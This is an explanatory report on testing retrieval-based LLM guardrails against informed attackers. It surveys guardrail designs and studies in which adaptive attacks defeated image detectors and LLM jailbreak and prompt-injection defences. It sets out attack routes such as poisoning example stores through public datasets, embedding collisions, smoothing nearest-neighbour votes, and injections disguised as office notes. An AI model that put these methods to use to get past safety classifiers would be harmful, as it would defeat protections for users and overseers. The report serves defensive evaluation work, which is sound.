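# How to evaluate guardrail robustness against attackers who know the retrieval step

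## What is a guardrail with a retrieval step, and how does it reach a verdict?

A guardrail is a classifier, separate from the large language model (LLM) it protects, that labels messages between the LLM and its users as safe or unsafe. When someone asks a chatbot for help with a crime, a guardrail can block the request before it reaches the chatbot, or block the reply before it reaches the user. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) defines an input guardrail as a function that maps a user's query to a probability of "safe" and of "unsafe", and an output guardrail as one that does the same for a query and response together.

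Chatbots refuse many harmful requests even without a guardrail, because their developers trained them to. Attackers usually get around that training with a jailbreak, a prompt worded so that the model complies anyway, for example by presenting the request as fiction or encoding it. Guardrails are a further defence against jailbreaks. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes guardrails that use hand-written rules, those that use trained classifiers and statistical tests, and those that use an LLM.

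Some newer guardrails add a retrieval step. Before labelling a request, they search an example store (a collection of labelled examples, rules or past attacks) for similar entries. The label then depends partly on what the search returns.

Developers add a retrieval step mainly to make the guardrail faster to fix. According to Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, most guardrails in production are LLMs with 7 to 12 billion parameters, fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled safety data, and a policy change means collecting new data and fine-tuning again. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Class-RAG*, say this takes several days to weeks. In Class-RAG, the guardrail they built at Meta, a new entry in the retrieval store takes effect within minutes to hours, depending on how fast the search index updates.

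Class-RAG scored only 0.229 on I2P++, a set of image-generation prompts unlike its training data, as measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Adding 1,691 examples to the store, without retraining, raised the score to 0.791. The added examples came from the same datasets as the test prompts, though from a separate split. The result therefore shows that new entries can help against a threat the builders already have samples of, but it is weak evidence about threats nobody has collected yet.

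Retrieval can also supply facts that a small classifier lacks. *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection* (Guo, Bian and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail built at Apple and gives the example of a music-app user who asks for songs like "I Deserve to Bleed". A classifier that doesn't know this is a song title may flag the request as unsafe.

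### Embeddings and nearest neighbours

To search by resemblance, a guardrail needs a measure of how alike two texts are. It gets this from an encoder, a model that turns a text into an embedding, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. Galinkin and Sablotny (2025), in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, compared four encoders whose embeddings had between 768 and 4,096 numbers. An encoder's training aims to place similar texts close together, but what counts as "similar" depends on the training. Some encoders learn to put a text near others that resemble it, and some learn to put a question near its answer. Neither objective takes harm into account, so a guardrail's builders are relying on harmful texts ending up near each other anyway.

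Encoders also have a maximum input length. One that Ronchetti examined cuts off every text after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the rest of the text doesn't affect the search.

Two measures of closeness are common. For embeddings u and v:

cosine similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

L2 distance = ‖u − v‖

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. Cosine similarity depends only on the vectors' directions and runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means they point the same way. L2 distance is the straight-line distance between the vectors, so 0 means they are identical.

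Cosine similarity and L2 distance can pick different nearest entries. Take a query at (1, 0) and stored entries at (2, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The entry at (2, 0) is nearer by cosine similarity (1 versus 0.8), but the entry at (0.8, 0.6) is nearer by L2 distance (0.63 versus 1). If all vectors have length 1, the two measures always agree, because the squared L2 distance then equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity. The choice can matter in practice. Galinkin and Sablotny found L2 "very poor" compared with cosine similarity and reported only their cosine similarity results.

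Top-k retrieval returns the k stored entries whose embeddings are closest to the query's embedding. In the systems described here, k ranges from 1 to about 15.

### The guardrail as one function

Let x be the query, E the encoder, S the store and V the verdict model, the part that takes the query and the retrieved entries and gives the label. Then the whole guardrail G is

R(x) = the k entries d in S with the highest similarity between E(x) and E(d)

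G(x) = V(x, R(x))

Guo and colleagues write their guardrail in almost this form. V usually produces a number, and the guardrail blocks when that number exceeds a threshold set by the operator.

S needs one more line, because it changes over time. If W stands for the write path, meaning any route by which new entries reach the store, then

S(tomorrow) = W(S(today), new material)

A change to the store can therefore change the label a guardrail gives the same query, even if its models stay the same. Builders want this, but it also means that a test result holds only for the state of the store at the time of the test.

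### One request through Class-RAG

Class-RAG is an early design and a good one to follow step by step. Suppose a user types a prompt into an image generator.

An encoder called DRAGON RoBERTa turns the prompt into an embedding. Faiss, a search tool, then compares that embedding by L2 distance with the entries in two libraries, one of 3,484 safe prompts and one of 3,566 unsafe prompts. Chen and colleagues filled these libraries from a training set of about 61,000 prompts. For each concept in the set, they grouped the safe and unsafe prompts separately, into seven clusters each, and kept the prompts at the centres. Each entry contains the prompt, its label, its embedding and a short explanation of the label written by a larger model.

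The search returns the two nearest safe entries and the two nearest unsafe ones. The tally of labels is thus always two against two, whatever the user typed, and the verdict has to come from a comparison of the contents. All four examples, with their explanations, go into one prompt together with the user's text, and that prompt goes to the verdict model. This is a version of Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, which Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on prompts in the same layout. (They also tried other numbers of examples and found that the gain levelled off at about eight.)

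During training, the model learned to write its answer first, then cite the examples it had used, then give its reasoning. In live use it stops after the first token, which saves time, and the guardrail uses the probability of the token "unsafe" as its score. Moderators therefore have no citations or reasoning to check for live verdicts, but they can still inspect the four retrieved examples.

### Threshold, vote, or a model that reads

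Class-RAG hands the retrieved examples to a language model. Simpler guardrails do without one.

The simplest guardrails reduce V to a similarity threshold. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*. It stores 13,811 English jailbreak prompts and blocks a query if the query's highest cosine similarity to any of them reaches the threshold. The researchers chose the threshold to catch as many attacks as possible while flagging at most 1% of harmless validation prompts. The guardrail caught 91.9% of the English attacks on a benchmark full of familiar jailbreak templates, but 3.3% on a more varied collection of unsafe prompts.

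When a store holds only attacks, adding entries can make the guardrail flag more harmless requests as well as more attacks. The score is a maximum, so a new entry can raise it but never lower it, and at a fixed threshold the guardrail either becomes stricter or stays the same. When Alanova and colleagues went from using a quarter of their store to using all of it, detection of English attacks on one benchmark rose from 94.8% to 98.1%, and false alarms rose from 63% to 80%. Those runs evidently used a much looser threshold than the 1% setting, so only the direction of the change applies to that setting.

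A vote among neighbours needs stored examples of both allowed and rejected prompts. *kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) introduced a recent example, the guardrail of the same name. In the standard configuration that Ronchetti describes, it stores 50 allowed and 50 rejected prompts for each task, finds the 13 nearest to the query and weights each by 1/d, where d is the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity). The score is the rejected neighbours' share of the total weight.

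Suppose one unsafe neighbour lies at distance 0.1 and two safe ones at 0.2 and 0.4. Their weights are 10, 5 and 2.5, so the score is 10/17.5, or 0.57, and the close unsafe neighbour outweighs the two safe ones. kNNGuard runs this kind of vote twice, on ordinary embeddings and on an LLM's internal activations at nine of its layers. It uses whichever score is further from 0.5, or blends the two if they are about equally far from it.

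With a threshold or a vote, anyone who can control which entries are retrieved, and at what distance, can determine the label. A verdict model that takes the retrieved examples as input also uses the query itself and its own training, and it can disregard a bad example. That should make it harder to mislead through retrieval alone. But it takes more compute to run, and its input includes text that an attacker may have written.

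### How the designs have developed

Later systems keep the basic plan of Class-RAG and change mostly two things, what the store holds and who may write to it.

ADRAG, Apple's September 2025 system, is built for speed. Guo and colleagues first train a "teacher" model of 395 million parameters on queries with retrieved examples attached, some of them deliberately misleading. They include these because the search can match on surface wording. A harmless remark about disliking the colour black, for instance, may retrieve a racist sentence in nearly the same words. They therefore corrupt the stored entries, swap the encoder and the similarity measure, admit loosely related matches and add typing errors, and train the teacher to give the right label regardless. A "student" model of 149 million parameters then learns to reproduce the teacher's output. The search takes about 2 milliseconds, and the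 whole guardrail takes under 6.

The ADRAG store grows while the system is in use. End users report content, staff review flagged queries, and a query enters the store once enough human and automatic labels agree on it. An LLM working from the written safety policy also adds invented examples of threats that have not yet appeared in traffic.

*MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) addresses the tendency of guardrails that store only attacks to block harmless requests that resemble them. It replaces single examples with "cells", each of which lists conditions for blocking a request and conditions for allowing a similar one. For example, a cell on persuasive requests about weapons blocks fictional or research framings that ask for operational detail, but allows requests to brainstorm defensive safety protocols. Each cell also records a strategy, such as role-play or obfuscation,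 so that it can apply to many topics.

Membrane first retrieves the 15 cells most similar to the query by cosine similarity. An LLM called the Retrieval Critic then labels each cell applicable, possibly applicable or not applicable, and drops those in the last group. If it rejects every cell, the two most similar to the query are kept anyway. The verdict model then makes its decision with the remaining cells in its prompt.

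Membrane writes its own cells, using pairs of queries, one harmful and one a harmless counterpart, and whether the guardrail judged each correctly. One LLM call decides whether to create, update or delete a cell or leave the store unchanged, and another drafts the text. Ordinary code then rejects drafts that break the format, nearly duplicate an existing cell or exceed the size limit.

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, November 2026) checks both the user's query and the model's answer, combining a similarity test with an LLM's assessment. It has three stores: known jailbreak prompts, summaries of attack strategies from research papers, and responses that models gave when a jailbreak worked. It immediately refuses a query that closely matches its three nearest stored prompts. It compares any other query with the strategy summaries. If the query passes, the protected model answers,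 and another agent compares the answer with the stored responses.

The system updates itself without human involvement. On a schedule, it searches for public jailbreak datasets, ranks them by likes and downloads, and copies prompts from them. It also summarises new papers. When the output check catches an attack that the input check missed, the prompt becomes a candidate for the prompt store. The input check takes 6.8 seconds on average, roughly a thousand times as long as ADRAG takes.

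| System | What the store holds | What the search returns | Verdict model | What feeds the store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-RAG (2024) | 7,050 labelled prompts with explanations | 2 safe and 2 unsafe entries | Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | Developers |
| ADRAG (2025) | Queries with labels | Top k, with k tuned on validation data | Student model, 149 million parameters | User reports, staff labels, synthetic examples |
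| Membrane (June 2026) | At most 200 cells | Top 5, from a pool of 15 that the critic screens | Qwen3-8B | Its own interactions |
| GuardrailAgent (November 2026) | About 2,400 prompts, 30 paper summaries, 900 responses | Top 3 for the prompt check | GPT-4.1-mini | Web datasets, papers, its own misses |

### Two kinds of error

A guardrail can err by letting an attack through or by blocking a harmless request. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve their goal, under a stated rule for success. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the guardrail blocks.

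Suppose a tester sends a chatbot 200 attacks and 200 harmless requests. Without a guardrail, the chatbot complies with 80 of the attacks. With a guardrail added, the guardrail blocks 170 of the attacks, and the chatbot refuses 10 of the other 30 and complies with 20. The guardrail also blocks 10 of the harmless requests. The attack success rate with the guardrail is then 20/200, or 10%, and the false refusal rate is 10/200, or 5%.

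The success rate depends on the stated rule. If every attack that passes the guardrail counts as a success, the same test gives 30/200, or 15%. Alanova and colleagues divide successful attacks by the number that got past their filter, which here would give 20/30, or 67%. The rate without the guardrail was 80/200, or 40%, so the guardrail appears to make matters worse even though it cuts successful attacks from 80 to 20. They warn of this effect and recommend looking at absolute numbers.

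False refusals need the same care. Choi and colleagues count refusals by the whole system, and in their tests the chatbot refused 0.9% to 1.6% of the harmless prompts even without a guardrail. In GuardrailAgent's tests, the guardrail wrongly flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts. One of these asked for a one-day itinerary in Rome and matched an ordinary trip-planning template that was labeled a jailbreak in a public dataset.

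Neither rate means much alone, since a guardrail that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero. Choi and colleagues combine the two rates in an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of attacks refused and the share of harmless requests admitted. The score is 0.92 in the example above, where the attack success rate is 10%, and 0 for the guardrail that blocks everything.

### Five places where an attacker can act

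Each part of the function G, together with the write path, is a possible point of attack.

- The query text, x. Every attacker controls this. A change of wording moves the embedding, and with it the retrieved examples, and it also changes what the verdict model reads.
- The encoder, E. Some guardrails use encoders that anyone can download, as Membrane does. An attacker with a copy can measure distances at home, without sending the guardrail a single query, and look for embedding collisions: two texts with different meanings whose embeddings are nearly the same.
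- The store, S. Someone who gains access to the database can insert, relabel or delete entries. Inserting or altering stored or training data so that the guardrail later errs as the attacker wishes is known as poisoning.
- The write path, W. Here the attacker needs no access to the database, because the system itself carries the material in. ADRAG accepts reports from end users, though it requires several labels to agree. GuardrailAgent copies from public datasets that have enough likes and downloads, and anyone can publish a dataset.
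- The verdict model, V. Text in the query, or in a retrieved entry, may sway it directly; Chen and colleagues list such prompt injection among the limitations of Class-RAG. In Membrane the Retrieval Critic is open to the same kind of influence, because it too is a language model that reads the query.

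## Why did defences that passed their authors' tests fail later?

Developers often use static tests, which run a guardrail against a fixed set of existing attacks that were not designed with it in mind. A real attacker can study the guardrail first and aim at one of the five places listed above. An adaptive attack is one designed or optimised against the particular defence under test. Between 2017 and 2025, four studies used adaptive attacks to break 42 defences, fully or partly. Few of the 42 compared inputs with stored examples, but the mistakes in their original tests could occur with any guardrail.

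### Ten detectors for altered images

The earliest of these studies concerned image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that people hardly notice, but enough that a classifier labels it wrongly. Attackers usually make one using the gradient, which measures how quickly the classifier's error changes as each pixel gets brighter. They change the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the error, recompute the gradient, and repeat. This requires white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the system's internals. An attacker with black-box access can only send queries and look at the outputs.

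Around 2017, several research groups proposed detectors that flag adversarial examples, much as a guardrail flags prompts. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten of them. They considered attackers who didn't know a detector existed, attackers who knew its design but not its parameters, and attackers who knew everything.

One detector, which read the classifier's internal activations, caught 99% of the adversarial examples made with two simple attacks. Carlini and Wagner then tried a stronger attack that still ignored the detector. The best version of the detector they could train caught 81% of these examples and wrongly flagged 28% of normal images. An attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector defeated it completely. Six of the ten detectors they tested did much worse than their authors believed, even when the attacker didn't know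 about them. Against a fully informed attacker, five of the ten added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

Another detector relied on a statistical difference between normal and adversarial images of handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border of the image, where normal digits almost always have pixels of zero and the existing attacks left small nonzero values. The difference disappeared on colour photographs. The detector had detected a side effect of the attacks its authors had tried, so an attacker could evade it by leaving the border unchanged. A guardrail that stores known jailbreaks can have a similar weakness. The similarity filter described earlier caught familiar templates but missed most other unsafe prompts.

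The study also shows how easily a tester can give up too soon and overestimate a defence. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack on a detector that used randomness failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the examples. They found that their attack was maximising a quantity that gradient methods handle badly. With a better objective, 98% of the examples got through, though they needed larger changes to the image than on an undefended classifier.

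### Hiding the gradient without removing the errors

A defence can make the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the classifier's errors. Suppose an image has a single pixel with brightness x = 0.52, and the classifier labels it correctly when x − 0.55 is negative. Raising x to 0.56 makes the label wrong. The gradient of x − 0.55 is 1, so an attacker who follows it raises x and soon finds the error.

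Now the developer adds a step that rounds x to one decimal before classification. Both 0.52 and 0.521 become 0.5, so a tiny change has no effect and the gradient is 0. An attack that follows the gradient stays where it started, so the defence passes the test. But 0.56 rounds to 0.6, and 0.6 − 0.55 is positive, so the same altered image still gets the wrong label. To find that image, the attacker can compute the gradient as if the rounding step weren't there and then check the result on the real system.

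*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) named this effect obfuscated gradients and described three forms. Gradients can be missing or wrong, as with rounding. They can vary at random because the defence changes the image randomly each time, or they can shrink to nothing or grow without limit because the defence passes the image through a very long chain of computations. Of nine defences at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness, seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

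One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. Its developers combined it with adversarial training, in which the classifier trains on adversarial examples generated during training. They reported 80% accuracy under attack, but Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves alone. The original results already included a warning sign, because a black-box attack had cut accuracy to 67%, further than the developers' white-box attack. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a working white-box attack should never do worse. Other warning signs are when random guessing finds errors that the gradient attack misses, or when attacks fail even with no limit on how much they may change the image.

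Top-k retrieval has similar jumps. Most small changes to a query leave the same k entries in the results, but some replace one entry with another. If a gradient attack fails against a guardrail with a retrieval step, these jumps may be the reason, so a tester should also try attacks that don't need gradients.

The two defences that held up in 2018 used forms of adversarial training. The better one kept 47% accuracy under attack on a standard set of small colour photographs. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still holds up in tests, but it scales poorly to large models, gives little protection against kinds of attack not used in training, and lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

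### Thirteen defences whose authors had tried adaptive attacks

Developers responded to these results by testing their defences against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated that almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They then broke all thirteen of the recent defences they examined, without needing new techniques. Many developers had reused an attack built for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

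One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps the k largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. This destroys the gradient, as its developers intended. They claimed 50.0% accuracy under attack for the adversarially trained version. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near each image, which smoothed out the jumps in the network's output, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

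Another defence added random noise to an image and checked whether the classifier's scores shifted more than they would for a normal image. Its developers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. Standard attacks tend to make the classifier either abnormally confident or almost undecided, and the test detected this. Tramèr and colleagues altered images so that their scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class, a technique similar to an embedding collision. When they also accounted for the noise, detection fell to 0%.

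No single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that evaluators cannot automate adaptive attacks and have to tailor them to each defence by hand.

### Twelve defences for language models

Testing became harder when the field turned to LLMs. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons. "Harmful" has no formal definition, whereas a wrong image label is easy to check. An attacker may submit any text at all, so there is no agreed limit on how much an attack may change the input. And text consists of separate words, so an attacker can't adjust it in tiny steps along a gradient. People often found better attacks on LLMs than algorithms did, although in image classification algorithms that needed little compute had outperformed people.

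*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that developers had gone back to static tests or ran generic attack algorithms with little compute. The paper examines twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that an LLM reads, such as an email, to make the LLM act against its user's wishes.

They used four families of attack:

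- **Gradient-based.** An algorithm estimates which words to swap. Nasr and colleagues found this unreliable for text and used it on only one defence.
- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacker LLM writes an attempt, sees the response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds per session. Training then adjusts the LLM to favour what worked. It also received the methods section of the paper that described the defence.
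- **Search.** An LLM rewrites the more promising earlier attempts, and another LLM scores the results from 1 to 10. Each case allowed up to 800 queries.
- **Human.** More than 500 people took part in an online contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. The organisers did not tell them which defences were in place.

The researchers tested each defence with the attacks they thought most likely to work against it. Three of the attack methods repeatedly propose attacks, score them, select the best and update their approach. Human attackers do much the same informally.

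The attack success rates originally reported for most of the twelve defences were near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The rate for MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, rose from 2% to 96%. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust. Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, and the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. The rate for Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, reached 100%. Two defences that depend on information hidden from the attacker also failed.

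Four of the twelve defences were stand-alone detectors, the type most similar to the guardrails in this report. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models fine-tuned on harmless prompts and known attacks. Model Armor is a closed Google product. Nasr and colleagues tested all four on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an LLM agent handles tasks such as email and travel bookings. The table shows their results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent.

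| Detector | Harmless tasks completed | Static attack success | Search attack success | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

The search attack succeeded at least 90% of the time against three detectors and 71% of the time against PIGuard. It received the detector's confidence score after every attempt, which is more feedback than many real attackers get. Many of the successful injections read like routine office notes, so a detector could hardly flag them without also flagging a lot of harmless text.

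### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues compared the search attack with the human contest on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search attack succeeded in 69% of them. For each combination, at least one person in the contest succeeded.

That comparison favours the humans, since hundreds of people could try each combination and the search ran only once. Three participants attempted all 29. The best scored 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues expect that the search would do considerably better with repeated runs, because its results vary a lot between runs. Still, the combined figure is the relevant one for a tester, because a guardrail in public use also faces many people at once, and one success may be enough to do harm.

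Nasr and colleagues point out that these figures cannot be used to rank the defences. They followed each original paper's procedure, so some rates measure whether a model answers a harmful request, some measure whether an agent carries out an injected task, and one measures whether a model prints a fixed phrase. They also chose different attacks for different defences. Even on the same benchmark, the rate depends heavily on the agent. PIGuard's rate is 71% with Gemini 2.5 Pro but 49% with GPT-5 Mini, which is harder to attack even without a detector.

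The twelve also leave out an important kind of defence. Systems such as CaMeL fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, so an injection can't change the plan. These systems suit only some tasks, and Nasr and colleagues skipped them because the attacks would have failed by design in most of the chosen scenarios. In June 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* still listed as an open question whether defences that control an agent's actions survive strong adaptive attacks.

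### What the original tests got wrong

Developers often train a defence on known attacks and then test it on a fixed set of similar ones. A low attack success rate may then mean only that the defence has learned those attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, with the small model Qwen3-4B, the strongest static attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the strongest adaptive attack. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points. Some developers now test against both kinds of attack, as in *PIPETTE* (2026), a defence against prompt injection.

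Some defences passed because they were tested with generic attacks on small budgets. A test that runs an optimisation algorithm isn't adaptive if the algorithm doesn't take the defence into account. GCG, a common gradient-based attack on LLMs, uses 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a string of 20 tokens. The search attack needed a median of 46 queries in the cases where it beat PIGuard. The two attacks have different goals, so these counts aren't directly comparable, but a test that uses many queries isn't necessarily strong. Stopping a test early can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Against one defence, the reinforcement-learning attacker scored poorly at first, then found a few partial successes and improved rapidly.

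Experts used to have to design an attack for each defence, but AI agents can now do part of this work. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), the best agent broke only 21% of a set of image defences by itself. In *Claudini* (2026), agents invented white-box attack algorithms that reached up to 80% success against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open safety model, while existing algorithms reached at most 50%. The 2020 view that nobody can automate adaptive attacks is now out of date. Humans' advantage over automated search may also have shrunk since 2025.

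**Flaws in the code can make a defence look robust.** SABRE, an image defence published at a leading security conference in 2024, reportedly cut the success rate of the best attacks from 29% to 11%. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found that the test code replaced a useful gradient with a much worse approximation. He changed one line, and accuracy under attack fell to 0%. SABRE's developers released three more versions of the code, and he broke each with another one-line change. The original results had already looked suspicious, because on a speech dataset the system scored 83.57% without an attack and up to 95.68% under attack.

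Simpler bugs in guardrail tests can have the same effect. For instance, if the test code counts a timeout or a garbled reply as a blocked attack, the attack success rate falls for reasons unrelated to the guardrail.

**Automatic graders can miss successful attacks.** Most tests of LLM defences use another model to decide whether an attack succeeded. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared such graders with human labels on 596 responses. Three general-purpose LLMs flagged between 6% and 65% of the responses that people had labelled harmful. With the weakest, a defence that let through 100 harmful responses would appear to have let through about 6. A classifier built for the task flagged 97% of the harmful responses, but about one in six of the responses it flagged was harmless.

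A grader's mistakes can make attacks, as well as defences, look more effective than they are. Some attacks try many variations of a prompt and count as successful if the grader flags any response, which gives the grader many chances to be wrong. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after a correction for false positives.

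An attack algorithm that optimises against a grader will also find the grader's weak points. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacker learned to repeat the target phrase many times, which raised its score without revealing much about the defence, so they checked all their successful attacks by hand. Rando and colleagues describe a problem specific to filters. A filter that resembles the grader blocks exactly the responses the grader would have flagged, so it scores almost perfectly even if both miss the same harmful responses. A guardrail's verdict model and the grader should therefore not be the same model or closely related models.

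### Do detectors still stop unsophisticated attackers?

Perhaps few attackers run reinforcement learning against a guardrail, and a detector could still be worthwhile if it stops everyone else. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, calling detectors a useful but limited component that can block some unsophisticated attacks.

Their own results support the objection for only some detectors. The static attack in the table is a well-known template, about the least sophisticated attack available. PIGuard cut its success rate from 30% to 0% and Protect AI cut it to 15%, but PromptGuard and Model Armor each reduced the number of successful attacks by only two or three out of about 80 cases. PIGuard and Protect AI also cut the share of harmless tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. They might block fewer simple attacks if operators tuned them to an acceptable rate of false alarms. Carlini and Wagner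 recommended in 2017 that developers report how many attacks a detector catches when it flags only 1% of normal inputs, and a claim about unsophisticated attackers needs at least that figure.

A better version of the objection is about how much effort an attack takes. Security researchers usually don't count a defence as robust if it only slows an attacker down a little, and raising the median from 13 queries to 46 makes almost no difference to an automated attack. Larger delays can matter, though. The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that the expert time needed to find them is rising for some models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies gives the example of models for which that time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within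 six months. These figures cover whole systems, so they don't show how much any detector contributed.

Seven hours of expert work would deter a casual attacker who has to do it alone. But once someone publishes a working jailbreak, others can copy it in seconds. How long the protection lasts then depends on how quickly the developers find out and respond. Developers of a guardrail with a retrieval step could respond quickly by adding the published jailbreak to the example store.

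## How have defences built on similarity search fared against informed attackers?

Adding a published jailbreak to the example store helps only if later versions of the jailbreak still land near the stored copy. Developers relied on this kind of similarity long before guardrails had a retrieval step, in image classifiers that look up nearest neighbours, defences that remember past queries, and software that matches photos against a list of banned ones. Researchers with some knowledge of how these systems work have attacked all of them.

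### Checking a classifier against its neighbours

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) proposed checking a neural network's answers against its training data. Each layer of the network turns an image into a list of numbers, much like an embedding. At every layer, the classifier finds the 75 training images whose lists are closest to that of the new image. It then predicts the label that the neighbours across all layers support best.

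The classifier also gives each prediction a credibility score. It counts the neighbours that disagree with the prediction and compares this count with those for a separate calibration set of normal images. An adversarial example should have neighbours with mixed labels and therefore a low score.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, two existing attacks each cut the plain network's accuracy to 0.7%. The neighbour-based classifier got 94.4% right under one attack but only 16.8% under the other. Papernot and McDaniel also tried an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knew the training set and altered an image until its first-layer output resembled that of a chosen image from another class. This worked on 19.6% of the MNIST digits and 70.0% of a set of house-number photos. They still considered the classifier robust to this attack because, in their view, many of the altered images had become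 ambiguous to people too.

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, assumed an attacker who knew the training set, the network's parameters, k, the distance measure and the calibration set. Their attack also only had to find an input whose neighbours mostly had the wrong label, which is easier than imitating one particular image at the first layer.

The difficulty is that a stored image either is among the k nearest or isn't, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. This is a case of the obfuscated gradients described earlier. Let η be the typical distance to the k-th neighbour. A stored image at distance r gets a full vote if r is at most η, and otherwise no vote. Sitawarin and Wagner replaced this jump with a smooth curve:

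vote(r) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(r − η)))

They set the steepness α to 4. If η is 1, an image at distance 1.1 now gets a vote of 0.40, and one at 0.9 gets 0.60. Moving slightly towards an image with the wrong label therefore raises that image's vote slightly, which gives the attack a gradient to follow.

The new attack cut accuracy from 98.83% to 17.44% without changing any pixel by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Papernot and McDaniel's attack left accuracy at 88.91% under the same limit. Rejecting every image with a credibility score below 0.1 would still have let through 28% of the new adversarial examples, and would have lowered accuracy on normal digits to 91.15%. The new attack was not designed to raise the credibility score.

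A year later, Sitawarin and Wagner (2020) improved the attack in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* and measured the average change, as an L2 distance, that it needed to fool each model. The attack needed a change of 1.40 for the plain network, 1.75 for the neighbour-based classifier, and 2.83 for an adversarially trained network with no neighbour search. The neighbour search therefore added some robustness, but less than adversarial training did.

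The defence did better when the attack also had to make every neighbour agree on the wrong label, because the average change rose to 4.03, large enough for people to see easily. Requiring the neighbours to agree almost unanimously might therefore be a useful filter, at least for digits, though Sitawarin and Wagner warn that a better attack could overturn this result.

### A store of billions of images

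A much larger database might be harder to attack. In *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search*, Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019) built databases of up to 50 billion web images. Their defence finds the 50 nearest neighbours of an incoming image, classifies those instead of the image, and takes a weighted average of the predictions.

On ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes, an attack that ignored the defence cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 76.1% to 3.8%. With the defence, accuracy was 46.2% under the same attack and 68.1% on normal photos. For these results, the defence used a database of one billion images with hashtags relevant to the task, which worked better than a database of 50 billion images chosen at random.

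Dubey and colleagues then varied what the attacker knew. An attacker who had the network, the encoder and the whole database largely defeated the defence. In another test, the attacker and the defender each had 500 million images, with varying overlap between the two sets. The defence worked when the overlap was small, but accuracy fell rapidly as it grew. Dubey and colleagues acknowledge that the defence relies on secrecy, but argue that it may be practical because an attacker would struggle to collect the same hundreds of millions of images.

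Their attacks were fairly weak, however. Each ran for only 10 steps, whereas Sitawarin and Wagner's attacks keep updating the set of neighbours as the image changes. When Sitawarin and Wagner rebuilt the defence for MNIST, their 2019 attack needed an average change of 2.01 to fool it, and their 2020 attack needed 1.26. Fooling the plain network took a change of 1.40, so the defence looked better than no defence under the older attack and worse under the newer one. They didn't test the defence on ImageNet, and it is unclear how well the full-size version would resist attack.

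The argument from secrecy is also much weaker for guardrails, because their stores are tiny by comparison and GuardrailAgent fills its store from public datasets that an attacker can download.

### Defences that remember past queries

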